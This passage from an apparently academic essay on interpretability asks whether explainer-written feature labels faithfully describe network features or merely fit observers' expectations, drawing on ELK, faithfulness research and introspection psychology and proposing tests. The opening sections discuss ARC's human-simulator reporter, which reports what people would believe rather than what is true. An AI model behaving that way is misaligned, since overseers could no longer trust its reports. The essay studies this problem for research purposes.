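ARC's argument about equal training loss also assumes that the reporter learned from human answers to the questions it will face. Prompted explainers did not learn from human answers about features, so the argument doesn't apply to them. There is a weaker reason to expect similar behaviour. Language models learn to predict what people write, and people write about buffers in chemistry and computing. Christiano and colleagues wrote that language models might become harder to understand as they improved, and that it would then be increasingly unclear whether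 the models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. Gap-filling by a prompted explainer therefore resembles the behaviour ARC describes, but ARC's account of training doesn't explain it. Researchers can study how often it happens by withholding the activations from the explainer.

The premise about training does hold for the explainers that Li and colleagues trained, with Neuronpedia's labels in place of human answers. The theorem on learnable mistakes suggests that a highly capable explainer would copy the mistakes in those labels if they were learnable. Yet the best explainer had a slightly higher average simulation score than the labels it learned from (45.6 against 43.3, where 100 is a perfect correlation).

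Many of the mistakes probably followed no pattern that the explainer could detect from a feature's direction, so training on many features averaged them out. Training would not average out a consistent mistake, such as always naming the topic of the strongest passages. The scores might not reveal it either, because Li and colleagues trained the judge on Neuronpedia labels too, and it may have learned to treat the mistake as correct.

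More importantly, the truth is easier to observe for a feature than for the diamond. In ARC's problem, the people checking the answers cannot see what happened. But anyone who can run the network can record a feature's activations on any passage, and the usual detection and simulation scores compare the label's predictions with that record. Choosing labels by these scores therefore disfavors a label that fits an observer's expectations but is wrong about the tested passages.

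It has no effect on labels that differ only elsewhere. This is the counterpart of the theorem on error-free evaluators. The labels "cooking instructions" and "the word 'until'" could score equally well on a test of whole passages if every activating passage were a recipe and no other passage contained the word. Adding news reports that contain "until" would separate them. Adding cameras to the vault is less dependable, because a sufficiently capable system might fool those too.

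The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also limited its problem to questions with clear answers in human terms, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The question "What does this feature do?" may not have a clear answer. OpenAI warned in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that humans do not understand or have words for. ARC called the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty in its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*. Friedl and colleagues set that difficulty aside by assuming that the AI and its developers use the same variables.

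*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a model that can distinguish queries about whether something is true from queries about what a person would say. It concedes that this does not fully resolve the problem for internal representations that the model cannot put into words. For such a feature, even a perfect translator could give only the nearest human concept, which a reader might have guessed anyway.

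The analogy is therefore strongest for explainers that learn from existing labels or from approval. It still applies to prompted explainers that follow their prior when the evidence contradicts it, but not to explainers that accurately summarize bad examples.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers studying explanation had drawn a similar distinction before ARC's report. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In one of their examples, a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations, so its output will tend to be plausible but isn't guaranteed to be faithful. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand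 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by rating explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, and evaluations that use reference answers written by people also favor plausible explanations. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when they saw sensible-looking words and would therefore make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

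Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. This fits training and selection fairly well, since the incentive is explicit in the loss or the score. It fits gap-filling less well, because a prompted explainer can fall back on its prior even if nobody rewards it for being convincing.

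A label's plausibility depends on how readers react to it, so "the word 'until'" can be both plausible and faithful. Whether a label is expectation-fitted depends instead on what would have made the explainer write something else. An expectation-fitted label could strike most people as odd if it follows the expectations of a judge model.

Faithfulness alone does not distinguish the two kinds of label either. Jacovi and Goldberg say that every explanation is an approximation that by definition loses information, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure those degrees, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions from the available proxies can vary across tasks and models. Even a perfect measure of accuracy would not show where a label's errors came from, as with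 the first buffer label.

One test that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature counts a method as unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. An explainer that fits labels to an observer's expectations makes the opposite error, giving the same label to two features that behave differently. If a researcher fine-tuned a network and reran such an explainer on the same passages to see whether a feature had changed, the explainer would return the old label.

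## Cases where the two kinds are hard to separate

A short label works only if its reader can fill in what it leaves out. "The word 'stop'" doesn't mention that the text is in English, and readers assume it anyway. This dependence on the reader supports an argument against the whole distinction:

1. Every efficient short code relies on what its reader already expects.
2. A feature label is a short code, and a good label is an efficient one.
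3. Every good label is therefore fitted to the reader's expectations.

If the argument works, "expectation-fitted" describes good labels as well as bad ones.

### Wording and truth

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, prove something close to the opening premise. Let $M$ be the meaning that a speaker wants to convey and $C$ the context. The entropy $H(M)$ is the average number of bits it takes to single out the meaning, and $H(M\mid C)$ is the average number that someone who knows the context still needs. Whenever the context carries information about the meaning,

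$$H(M\mid C) < H(M)$$

An efficient language conveys only the information that context doesn't supply, so its words look ambiguous out of context. "Run" has many meanings in a dictionary but few in a conversation about baseball. *Source codes in human communication* (2019) adds that speech is easiest to understand when speakers do what listeners expect. The view of labels as a code fits with *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which treats interpretability as a problem of communication between humans and machines.

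Expectations can influence a label without determining whether it is true. For example, a reader might know that a feature activates somewhere in recipes and consider four functions possible. An efficient code gives the shortest strings to the most likely functions.

| The feature activates on | Reader's probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Names of ingredients | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cooking verbs | 1/4 | 10 |
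| Numbers | 1/8 | 110 |
| The word "until" | 1/8 | 111 |

This code uses 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for a code that ignores the reader's expectations. Those expectations determine which function gets the one-digit string, but the explainer still has to send the string for the function the feature actually has. If the feature activates on "until", the explainer sends 111, however unlikely the reader thought that function was.

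An expectation-fitted explainer would send 0 for every feature. If the reader's probabilities were accurate, it would be right half the time, yet its labels would carry no information. With $L$ for the label, $F$ for the function and $E$ for the expectation, the number of bits that the label adds to what the reader already expects is

$$I(L;F\mid E)=1.75 \text{ (efficient explainer)},\qquad 0 \text{ (expectation-fitted explainer)}$$

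By this measure the two explainers are opposites. The argument fails because it uses "fitted to expectations" in two senses. Piantadosi and colleagues allow for the difference when they note that a language could be ambiguous without being efficient, for instance if it leaves out information that context does not supply.

This reply weakens as labels get shorter. With one bit per label, the best the explainer can do is send 0 for ingredients and 1 for everything else. A reader who sees 1 will guess cooking verbs, which is wrong for every feature that activates on numbers or "until". The explainer is faithful, but much of what the reader believes comes from expectation. With no bits, the reader guesses ingredients every time, as with the expectation-fitted explainer.

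English labels can carry far more information than that, though not equally for every feature. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that a language has a limited supply of easy words, and that being clear often takes more effort, as when pilots say "Bravo" for the letter B. People have short words for things they often talk about. A feature that does something unusual needs a longer description, so a tight word limit makes its label more likely to describe something familiar instead.

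The proof also assumes that speaker and listener have very similar coding schemes, but an explainer and its human reader may not. For example, an explainer might leave out "in lower case" because another language model would assume it, while a human would take the label to cover capitals too. The label would then be true as the model reads it but false as the human does, so someone has to decide how to read the label before checking it against the feature's function.

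### What else goes wrong in a label

A label's error splits into two parts:

$$D(\ell)=\underbrace{D^*(k)}_{\text{compression loss}}+\underbrace{D(\ell)-D^*(k)}_{\text{excess}}$$

The 32-word buffer label, for instance, had an excess of at least 0.19. Any error that expectation-fitting adds is part of the excess, since a better label of the same length exists. The excess also includes the effects of noise, unrepresentative examples, a careless reader and a weak explainer.

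In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example of plain incompetence in an explainer. They first fine-tuned the explainer, which reads a feature's direction, on labels from Neuronpedia. They then had it write several labels for each new feature, asked another model to write texts that fitted each label, and ran those texts through the network. The labels whose texts activated the feature most strongly became good examples for further training, and competing labels that did worse became bad examples. They ran this procedure twice.

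For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the explainer's first label was "HTML tags and their attributes". After one round of the extra training, its label described the opening tag for a table footnote, and after two rounds it described superscript tags. Texts written from the last label reliably activated the feature, but texts written from the first two never did.

The mistake in the middle label belongs to neither kind. Expectation is a poor explanation because few observers would expect a feature for table footnotes, and so is brevity because "HTML superscript tags" is shorter. Superscripts often mark footnotes, so the explainer had probably detected something real about the feature and described it wrongly.

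Some expectation-fitted labels have no excess, so a lack of excess doesn't rule them out either. The six cases below test the definitions where error alone is a poor guide. Four of them (the lucky guess, the vague label, the feature with two triggers and the charitable reading) show that the distinction is a matter of degree.

### When the expected label is correct

If a feature does what people expect it to do, a faithful explainer and one fitted to human expectations write the same true label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a similar case from early twentieth-century Berlin. A horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts seemed to confirm it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been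 responding to small changes in the questioner's posture, so his answers were correct as long as the questioner expected the correct number.

Studying one correct label can't reveal whether the explainer was describing the feature faithfully or simulating human expectations. The distinction applies to the explainer rather than to the label itself, because it depends on what the explainer would have written for a different feature. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the label, but someone who takes its accuracy as evidence about the explainer's other labels may be misled.

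A guess can also be correct when there was no firm expectation. Šekrst and Geld use a condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who called a belief sensitive when the believer would not hold it if it were false. A lucky guess isn't sensitive. If the explainer guessed whatever an observer would have guessed, the label is true and expectation-fitted. A label that is true because the explainer happened to pick the right topic at random is neither faithful nor expectation-fitted.

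Most lucky guesses make up only part of a label. One of Šekrst and Geld's examples describes a state that activates on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Suppose an explainer wrote this as a feature label after seeing only marked passages. It would have gotten the words from the marks, but it would have had to guess the part about softening bad news, because the passages don't show what the network does next.

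Even if the guess were right, one half of the label would be sensitive and the other insensitive, so it makes sense to judge each clause separately and give a mixed verdict. Šekrst and Geld reach a graded standard differently, by arguing that an explanation should get credit in proportion to how many of its predictions about altered states are right.

### Labels too vague to be false

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations of a network to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against them. The label "text" fails this requirement for a language model's feature. It is true of every feature and tells us nothing about any particular one, so the explainer could have written it without examining the feature. Formally, it counts as expectation-fitted, since no change in the feature's function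 would change it, but unlike the usual case, it asserts nothing that could mislead. It is more accurate to say that it isn't a description at all.

Real labels usually contain some information about the feature. He et al. discuss a Gemma 2 9B feature for which Neuronpedia's default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Their own explainer linked the feature to the programming language Dart and its library for building apps. A text about buttons on a web page, written from the Neuronpedia label, didn't activate the feature, while a text written from their explainer's label activated it more strongly than any passage in Neuronpedia's records. The second text mentioned several parts of the library, so the result doesn't show which of them are needed to activate the feature.

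A zero on this test doesn't show that the broad label is false, either. A feature that activates only on Dart code will stay inactive on most texts about programming, even though "programming" correctly describes every text that activates it. Brevity doesn't justify leaving out Dart, because "the Dart programming language" has four words and the Neuronpedia label has eleven. But the Neuronpedia label probably did depend on the feature's function, because the explainer responded to large differences between features, though not to smaller ones. If the feature had activated on poems, the explainer would presumably have given it a different label.

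Another label in the same paper shows that a true but overly broad description can easily be mistaken for an invention. GPT-5 labeled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". According to He and colleagues, the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and GPT-5's label is plausible but spurious. But "hates" is such a verb, so if they are right about the feature, the label is true of every activating passage. It also covers thousands of other verbs that don't activate the feature.

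Whether expectation produced GPT-5's label depends on which alternatives we consider. The explainer might well have written the same label for a feature that activated on "Loves" or "Knows", but surely not for one that activated on "Monday". The label therefore depends on whether a verb activates the feature, but not on which verb. Grammar books contain the category but not the film titles, so a preference for the familiar is a reasonable explanation of why the explainer gave the category and left out the titles.

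Labels like this also make different features look alike. In the same layer as the "Hates" feature, Neuronpedia described one feature as technical terms related to web development and design, and another as technical terms related to databases and software development, though their directions are dissimilar. The trained explainer described the first as page styling and the second as code that fills and updates databases. Across 2,000 features, He and colleagues found such near-collisions at a rate of 15.9 per cent for the default Neuronpedia labels and 3.7 per cent for the trained explainer's. The lower rate shows that the trained explainer's labels are more specific, but it doesn't by itself show that the added details are true.

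### Missing words and unrelated triggers

Some features may have no human word. Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose new words, or neologisms, for the machine concepts. A useful neologism should be general enough for people to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. Their demonstrations are modest and concern control more than description. One new word lets a user set the length of a model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied.

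Compression loss depends on the available vocabulary. When no word exists for a feature, an explainer has to use the nearest familiar one. If it chose that word because it fits the function better than any other, the label is lossy but faithful, even if it fits badly, and nearly all of its error is compression loss. If someone later coined a word for the feature, $D^*(k)$ would fall and the same label would have an excess over it, even though neither the feature nor the explainer had changed.

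The label's classification changes if the explainer chose the word because it was familiar. Readers also can't see how far the nearest word is from what the feature represents, so they will assume that a feature labeled "irony" represents irony. A label such as "something close to irony" would mislead them less.

A feature for a single concept that has no word can look like a feature with several unrelated triggers. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that activates on Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. A reader sees one concept because English has the word "Texas", without which the same state would look like a list. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a common view in philosophy that a state's content depends on its effects as well as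 its causes. If the network treated all three cities alike in its later computation, that would be evidence for a single concept, though it might not be enough to identify which one.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) looked for separate triggers for each feature by collecting 1,000 strongly activating passages, sorting them into five groups by meaning, and having a language model label each group. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning, the labels included quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

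A feature's five labels may not all describe real triggers, because the method makes five groups whether or not the feature has five triggers. Kopf and colleagues measured how often a text written from a label activated a GPT-2 XL neuron more than a control text did, where chance is 0.5. Each neuron's best label scored 0.85 on average, but the average over all five labels was 0.65.

Suppose, though, that a feature really has two triggers. In an invented case, 90 per cent of its activating passages are computer code with semicolons and 10 per cent mention Mozart. The prompt allows only one interpretation, and the explainer writes "Mozart". The judge tests each label on activating passages and on random text that contains neither trigger:

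$$\text{semicolons: } \tfrac12(0.9+1)=0.95 \qquad\qquad \text{Mozart: } \tfrac12(0.1+1)=0.55$$

The feature activates on Mozart, and the explainer would not have written the label otherwise. But the activations also support a label about semicolons. If the explainer left out the semicolons because Mozart is the more recognizable topic, the label is faithful in what it includes, but human expectations determined which pattern it describes.

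When the more common trigger accounts for a share $p$ of the activating passages, choosing the rarer one for the label adds an error of $p-\tfrac12$. This added error is 0.4 here and falls to zero when the triggers are equally common. In that case, a labeler can choose the trigger people expect without making the label worse.

### Labels that need a charitable reader

In the remaining case, a label is true only if someone stretches the meaning of its words. A similar case arises in the problem that led Christiano and colleagues to the human simulator. Suppose training could guarantee a reporter that only translates the predictor's state, using some dictionary from words to internal states. People's answers would still be the only feedback, so the feedback could not rule out a bad dictionary that made those answers true.

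In a reporter's translation, "The diamond is in the vault" could mean that the diamond is there or that the footage shows a diamond. If someone stole the diamond but the footage still showed it, the sentence would be false under the first meaning, which is the intended one, and true under the second. If people sometimes answered that the diamond was in the vault after such thefts in training, training would favor the second meaning. The reporter would then behave like a human simulator even though it translated consistently.

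Such dictionaries seem easy to find because Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes all of them true. His theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular network contains the necessary states, but a large network offers many ways to match a limited set of answers.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a physical system carry out a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the steps of the computation. Geiger and colleagues report that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many people that stricter criteria were necessary. They propose that the mapping must also survive interventions:

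$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

When a researcher makes a change $i$ inside the network $\mathcal L$, running the network and translating the result with $\tau$ must give the same outcome as translating $i$ with $\omega$ and running the proposed algorithm $\mathcal H$ with the translated change. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser mappings may allow too many claims about what a network represents.

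Even this condition rules nothing out if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then match any algorithm. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which cannot identify the indirect object of a sentence. The mappings still matched the results of an algorithm for that task under intervention 100 per cent of the time. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem but may miss information that networks store in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

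A reader supplies the mapping for a feature label. If a feature activates on "blanket", "soup" and "Sunday", the label "comfort" seems to fit. If it also activates on "invoice", a determined reader might recall the relief of getting paid. Write $D_r(\ell)$ for the error of a label under the reading $r$. If the reader may choose any reading after seeing the activations, then

$$\min_r D_r(\ell)=0 \quad\text{for every label } \ell$$

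and no label is ever wrong. The reading therefore has to be fixed before anyone looks at the feature. A judge model meets this requirement because it receives the label without the activations. People who see a label beside its activating passages don't, and they may stretch the words without noticing. *ELK Thought Dump* treats judging whether someone's beliefs are true as comparing them with one's own, so that a judge's mistaken beliefs produce mistaken verdicts. A reader who already thinks that the feature is about comfort is likely to accept the label for the same reason.

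The label "comfort", in its ordinary sense, does not fit "invoice". If the explainer wrote it because comfort was the expected theme, the label is expectation-fitted, and stretching its meaning to cover "invoice" only hides the error. But every label needs some interpretation, as the two readings of "tight end position" showed, and there is no sharp line between ordinary interpretation and stretching a label to make it fit.

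Sutter and colleagues found that, as training progressed in the Pythia models, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. As a rough guide, a label that fits under a short, ordinary reading similarly reflects the feature more than one that needs a special clause for every trigger. The people using a label have to decide how long its reading may become before the label counts as false, and more recordings of the feature's activations would not settle that.

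## Observations that could tell the two apart

Once readers agree on what a label means, they can count its errors, but they can't tell from the count why the explainer made them. A label that leaves out a condition can be wrong as often on the same text as a label that repeats what people expect.

### One feature, two labels

Suppose a feature activates on a number followed by a unit, such as "200 g" or "5 ml". One explainer labels it "units of measurement". Another labels it "cooking recipes", because most of the passages that activate it are recipes. A judge then uses each label to predict the feature's activity on 1,000 passages.

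| Passages | Number | Feature active | Prediction from "units of measurement" | Prediction from "cooking recipes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes with quantities | 90 | yes | yes | yes |
| Recipes without quantities | 10 | no | no | yes |
| Lab reports with quantities | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Text that mentions units without numbers | 20 | no | yes | no |
| Other text | 870 | no | no | no |

Each label leads to 20 errors, so each is 98 per cent accurate. With "units of measurement", all 20 are false alarms on sentences such as "a metre is longer than a yard". With "cooking recipes", ten are false alarms and ten are misses. Balanced accuracy puts "units of measurement" ahead, because each miss costs more when only 100 passages activate the feature:

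$$\text{units: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{100}{100}+\tfrac{880}{900}\right)\approx 0.99 \qquad\qquad \text{recipes: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{90}{100}+\tfrac{890}{900}\right)\approx 0.94$$

As with the labels for "stop", this ranking depends on the test passages. It would reverse if 200 of the inactive passages, instead of 20, mentioned units without numbers.

The location of the errors is more informative. Someone who skimmed the activating passages would expect a feature for recipes. That expectation doesn't match what the feature does on 20 passages: the ten recipes without quantities and the ten lab reports. The judge is right about all 20 when given the label "units of measurement" and about none of them when given "cooking recipes".

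A score of zero on the 20 conflicting passages was unavoidable, because the label states the expectation and the expectation is wrong in those passages. A judge that tossed a coin would get about ten of the 20 right but make about 500 errors across the whole collection. Success on the conflicting passages counts in a label's favour only if the label also does well on the rest.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) grades the evidence for a feature's description. A description has moderate support if it predicts the feature's activity on new active and inactive passages. Stronger support comes from counterexamples, from hard negatives (inactive passages that closely resemble active ones), and from checking that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The labels "units of measurement" and "cooking recipes" both meet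 the moderate standard. Hard negatives would reveal faults in both, because the feature is inactive on units without numbers and on recipes without quantities.

Even the location of the errors doesn't show what caused them, since an explainer that received only recipes might have written "cooking recipes" as a faithful description of them. To find the cause, researchers have to change something and see whether the label changes too.

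### Six tests

The table shows what to expect if a label's errors come from compression loss, expectation-fitting or plain error. Plain error means a mistake that neither brevity nor expectation explains, such as the label about table footnotes for a feature that activates on superscripts.

| What the researcher does | Compression loss | Expectation-fitting | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows more words | Errors fall as the missing detail returns | The label elaborates the expected theme, and errors on conflicting passages remain | No steady change |
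| Compares the label with a blind guess | Different content, and more accurate on conflicting passages | Same content | Different content, but no more accurate |
| Changes the function but not the visible evidence | The label changes to fit the new function | The label stays the same | The label may change, but the new one fits no better |
| Changes the explainer's prior but not the feature | Same content | The label follows the new prior | Any change has no predictable direction |
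| Offers fluent rival labels | The explainer picks the most accurate | It picks the most expected | It picks the accurate one if it had merely overlooked it, or shows no pattern |
| Intervenes on the feature | The predicted effects occur, along with some that the label omits | The effects that observers expect fail to occur, unless the expectation was right | The predicted effects fail to occur, and observers would not have expected them either |

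A real label can be wrong for several reasons at once, so mixed results are likely. Each test's result could also have another cause.

When researchers loosen the limit on label length, they need to count concepts rather than words, because "numbers with units" has no more words than "units of measurement". Suppose "units of measurement" is the best label an explainer can write with one concept. With two, it can write "numbers with units", which leads to no errors. An explainer that simulates human expectations might instead expand its label to "baking ingredient lists". If that covers 60 of the 90 recipes with quantities, the judge now misses the other 30 and all ten lab reports, which makes 40 errors. A looser limit can never raise the compression loss, so the increase from 20 errors to 40 must have another cause.

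A different elaboration could have reduced the errors by luck. "Recipes with quantities" also follows the expected theme, and it leads to only ten errors, all on lab reports. Researchers therefore need to check which errors remain as well as how many. The main confound is the judge, which may handle long labels badly. Parkhamchuk and Payne's judge did much worse with the experts' fuller label for "so far" than with the short one. Trying a second judge, or checking a few passages by hand, would help to separate the judge's mistakes from errors caused by the label.

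For a blind guess, the explainer reads the same passages with the activations removed. Here it would presumably write "cooking recipes". Comparing total errors would then be misleading, because the gain from "units of measurement" is

$$D(\ell_{\text{blind}})-D(\ell)=0.02-0.02=0$$

and it would look as if the activations had contributed nothing. In fact the two labels lead to different predictions on 40 passages, and each is right on 20 of them. Only the breakdown shows that "units of measurement" wins wherever the feature departs from the expectation.

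The main confound is that researchers chose those passages because they activate the feature, so a guesser who receives ten recipes has already learned something about it. Giving the guesser a random mix of passages removes this hint and leaves only the explainer's general prior. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports a similar control on systems that describe whole activations, in which a model with only the input text often did as well.

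### Changing the feature or the explainer

The definition of an expectation-fitted label can serve as a test. Researchers keep the passages the same, move the activation marks from "200 g" and "5 ml" to the word "until", and check whether the label changes.

This test can also show that an explainer is not at fault. If it wrote "cooking recipes" only because every example was a recipe with the whole text marked, its label will change when the marks change. The new function must be one the old label doesn't fit, so cooking verbs would be a poor choice.

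The main confound here is that invented marks may form a pattern unlike any real feature, which the explainer could reasonably treat as noise. Researchers can avoid this by using the marks of a second real feature that is active on the same passages. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a cruder version of the test, in which researchers randomize the weights of the whole network. In several settings the average scores stayed about the same, so those scores need not reflect anything the network had learned.

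Researchers can also leave the feature alone and change what the explainer expects. An honest explainer uses its prior too, so the test works only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh it. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two labels after seeing evidence $E$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{units}\mid E)}{P(\text{recipes}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{units})}{P(\text{recipes})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{units})}{P(E\mid \text{recipes})}$$

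Suppose an explainer learns only which passages activate the feature, and starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the label "recipes" over the label "units". Assume also that each label has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about any passage. Ten activating recipes with quantities fit both labels equally well, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for "recipes". If a second explainer started with odds of 9 to 1 for "units", the same evidence would leave those odds unchanged too. The two explainers would honestly give different labels.

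An activating lab report has a probability of 0.98 under "units" and 0.02 under "recipes", a ratio of 49. One such report shifts the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of recipes to 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of units. Even if the prior odds for recipes were 20 to 1, the report would leave units favoured by almost 2.5 to 1. An explainer that still chooses "recipes" after seeing the report is giving the evidence too little weight.

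The usual way to change the explainer's prior is to use a different model, but the main confound is that the new model may also be better or worse at the task. Another way is to tell the same model that the network was trained mostly on laboratory notebooks. This leaves the model's ability nearly unchanged, but it may then mention laboratories because it treats the remark as an instruction.

### Rival labels and interventions

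An explainer may write a poor label because it did not generate a better one. Researchers can test for this by giving it the marked passages and asking it to choose among "numbers with units", "cooking recipes" and "laboratory procedures". If it still picks "cooking recipes" when the passages include lab reports, neither the word limit nor the lack of a better candidate explains the choice. The candidate labels should be equally fluent and about equally long, or the explainer may choose by style.

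A correct choice is harder to interpret. The main confound is that recognizing a good label is easier than writing one, and the list may supply an idea the explainer lacked. An explainer could pick "numbers with units" every time and still write "cooking recipes" when it has no list to choose from.

Intervening on the feature tests the label's claims about output. If the feature promotes quantities, turning it up while the network writes about a train journey should add distances and times to the text. Someone who relied on "cooking recipes" would expect food. In the notation used earlier for the sparse autoencoder, a careful intervention changes the activation to

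$$x'=x+(f_i'-f_i)\,d_i$$

which adds only the change in the feature's strength, from $f_i$ to $f_i'$. Replacing $x$ with the autoencoder's rebuilt version would also remove everything that the autoencoder had failed to capture, and its absence could alter the output too.

Even this cleaner method can mislead, because the changed activation may be one that the network never produces itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a known counterexample, which is the main confound for this test. A direction can combine one component that tracks a concept but doesn't influence the output with another that influences the output but is normally dormant. Forcing that direction changes the answer through a route that the network doesn't otherwise use. The test can also miss a feature that the network uses, because switching it off may change nothing if another part of the network does the same job.

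Good comparisons for an intervention include changes of the same size in other directions and values that occur naturally. Asking observers for their predictions before the intervention also helps, because a label can imply a wrong prediction that no observer made. A label that describes only a feature's inputs may be faithful even if the intervention surprises everyone.

### Observers who gave the same reasons

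Psychologists compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with outsiders' guesses long before anyone labelled features. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments on such explanations and argued that people often have little access to the causes of their behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

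The review also describes an early experiment in which some people had a plausible rival explanation for how they had solved a problem. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most then thought of making a pendulum. Slightly under a third later reported that the swinging cord had helped. For some people, Maier first twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. This casts doubt on the correct reports too, since those people may have named the most plausible hint they had seen.

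Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgements with general theories about what causes what, which an outsider could apply without having been present. They quoted the psychologist Daryl Bem, who had argued in 1967 that if subjects' reports don't differ from observers' reports, we needn't assume the subjects have privileged knowledge.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea with a job application. Their subjects read a long file about a woman who wanted to become a counsellor at a crisis centre. Some versions of the file said that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some subjects also expected to meet her. The experimenters varied these five factors independently, so they could measure each factor's true effect by comparing average ratings with and without it.

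Subjects rated how much they liked the woman and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

| Rating | Correlation between subjects' and observers' reports | Correlation between subjects' reports and true effects |
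|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Observers were about as accurate as subjects on every rating. For intelligence, the observers' predictions correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Both groups could get this right from common knowledge of roughly what ought to affect a judgement of intelligence.

This result led Nisbett and Wilson to conclude that accuracy alone doesn't show awareness. They wanted reports to be more accurate than those of observers who had only a general description of the situation. They also called for "causal theory controls" in studies of expert judgement. A researcher might ask a stockbroker how a neighbouring broker weighs a company's figures, then check whether the stockbroker's account of his own method predicts his decisions better than his account of the neighbour's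 does.

In the blind-guess test, the explainer with activations corresponds to the subject, the same explainer without activations to the observer, and the recorded activations to the true effects. A label that scores 98 per cent is like the intelligence rating if the explainer without activations scores the same, because the high score then doesn't show that the explainer used the activations.

### Objections to the observer comparison

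Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the subjects' reports. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies didn't show that accurate reports were impossible.

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the thesis was unfalsifiable as stated and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistics. When they reanalysed the job-application experiment, they found clear evidence that subjects did have access to their mental processes. Part of their objection, according to Šekrst and Geld, was that the studies compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the subjects like the woman more and the other half like her less by the same amount. The average effect would be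 zero, so everyone who correctly reported an effect would count as mistaken.

Averages in tests of explainers can also hide that an explainer uses the activations for some features and guesses at others, so researchers should look at the results for each feature. Each correlation in the job-application study rests on only five pairs of averages, one pair for each factor. With so few pairs, unrelated values would reach a correlation of 0.77 or more about 6 per cent of the time.

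Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected to treating similar answers from subjects and observers as evidence that subjects lack access to their cognitive processes. A subject who remembers the cause will give the same answer as an observer who guesses it correctly. Likewise, when a feature does what people expect, an explainer that used the activations can produce the same label as a blind guess, so a match is weak evidence against the explainer. Beating the blind guess on conflicting passages is much stronger evidence that the explainer used the activations.

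*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On that view, a shopper could accurately report how they compared the stockings without knowing that position had influenced the comparison. Researchers who test labels need to be equally clear about what a label is meant to describe. A label that correctly names what activates a feature isn't wrong just because it leaves out how the earlier layers detect it.

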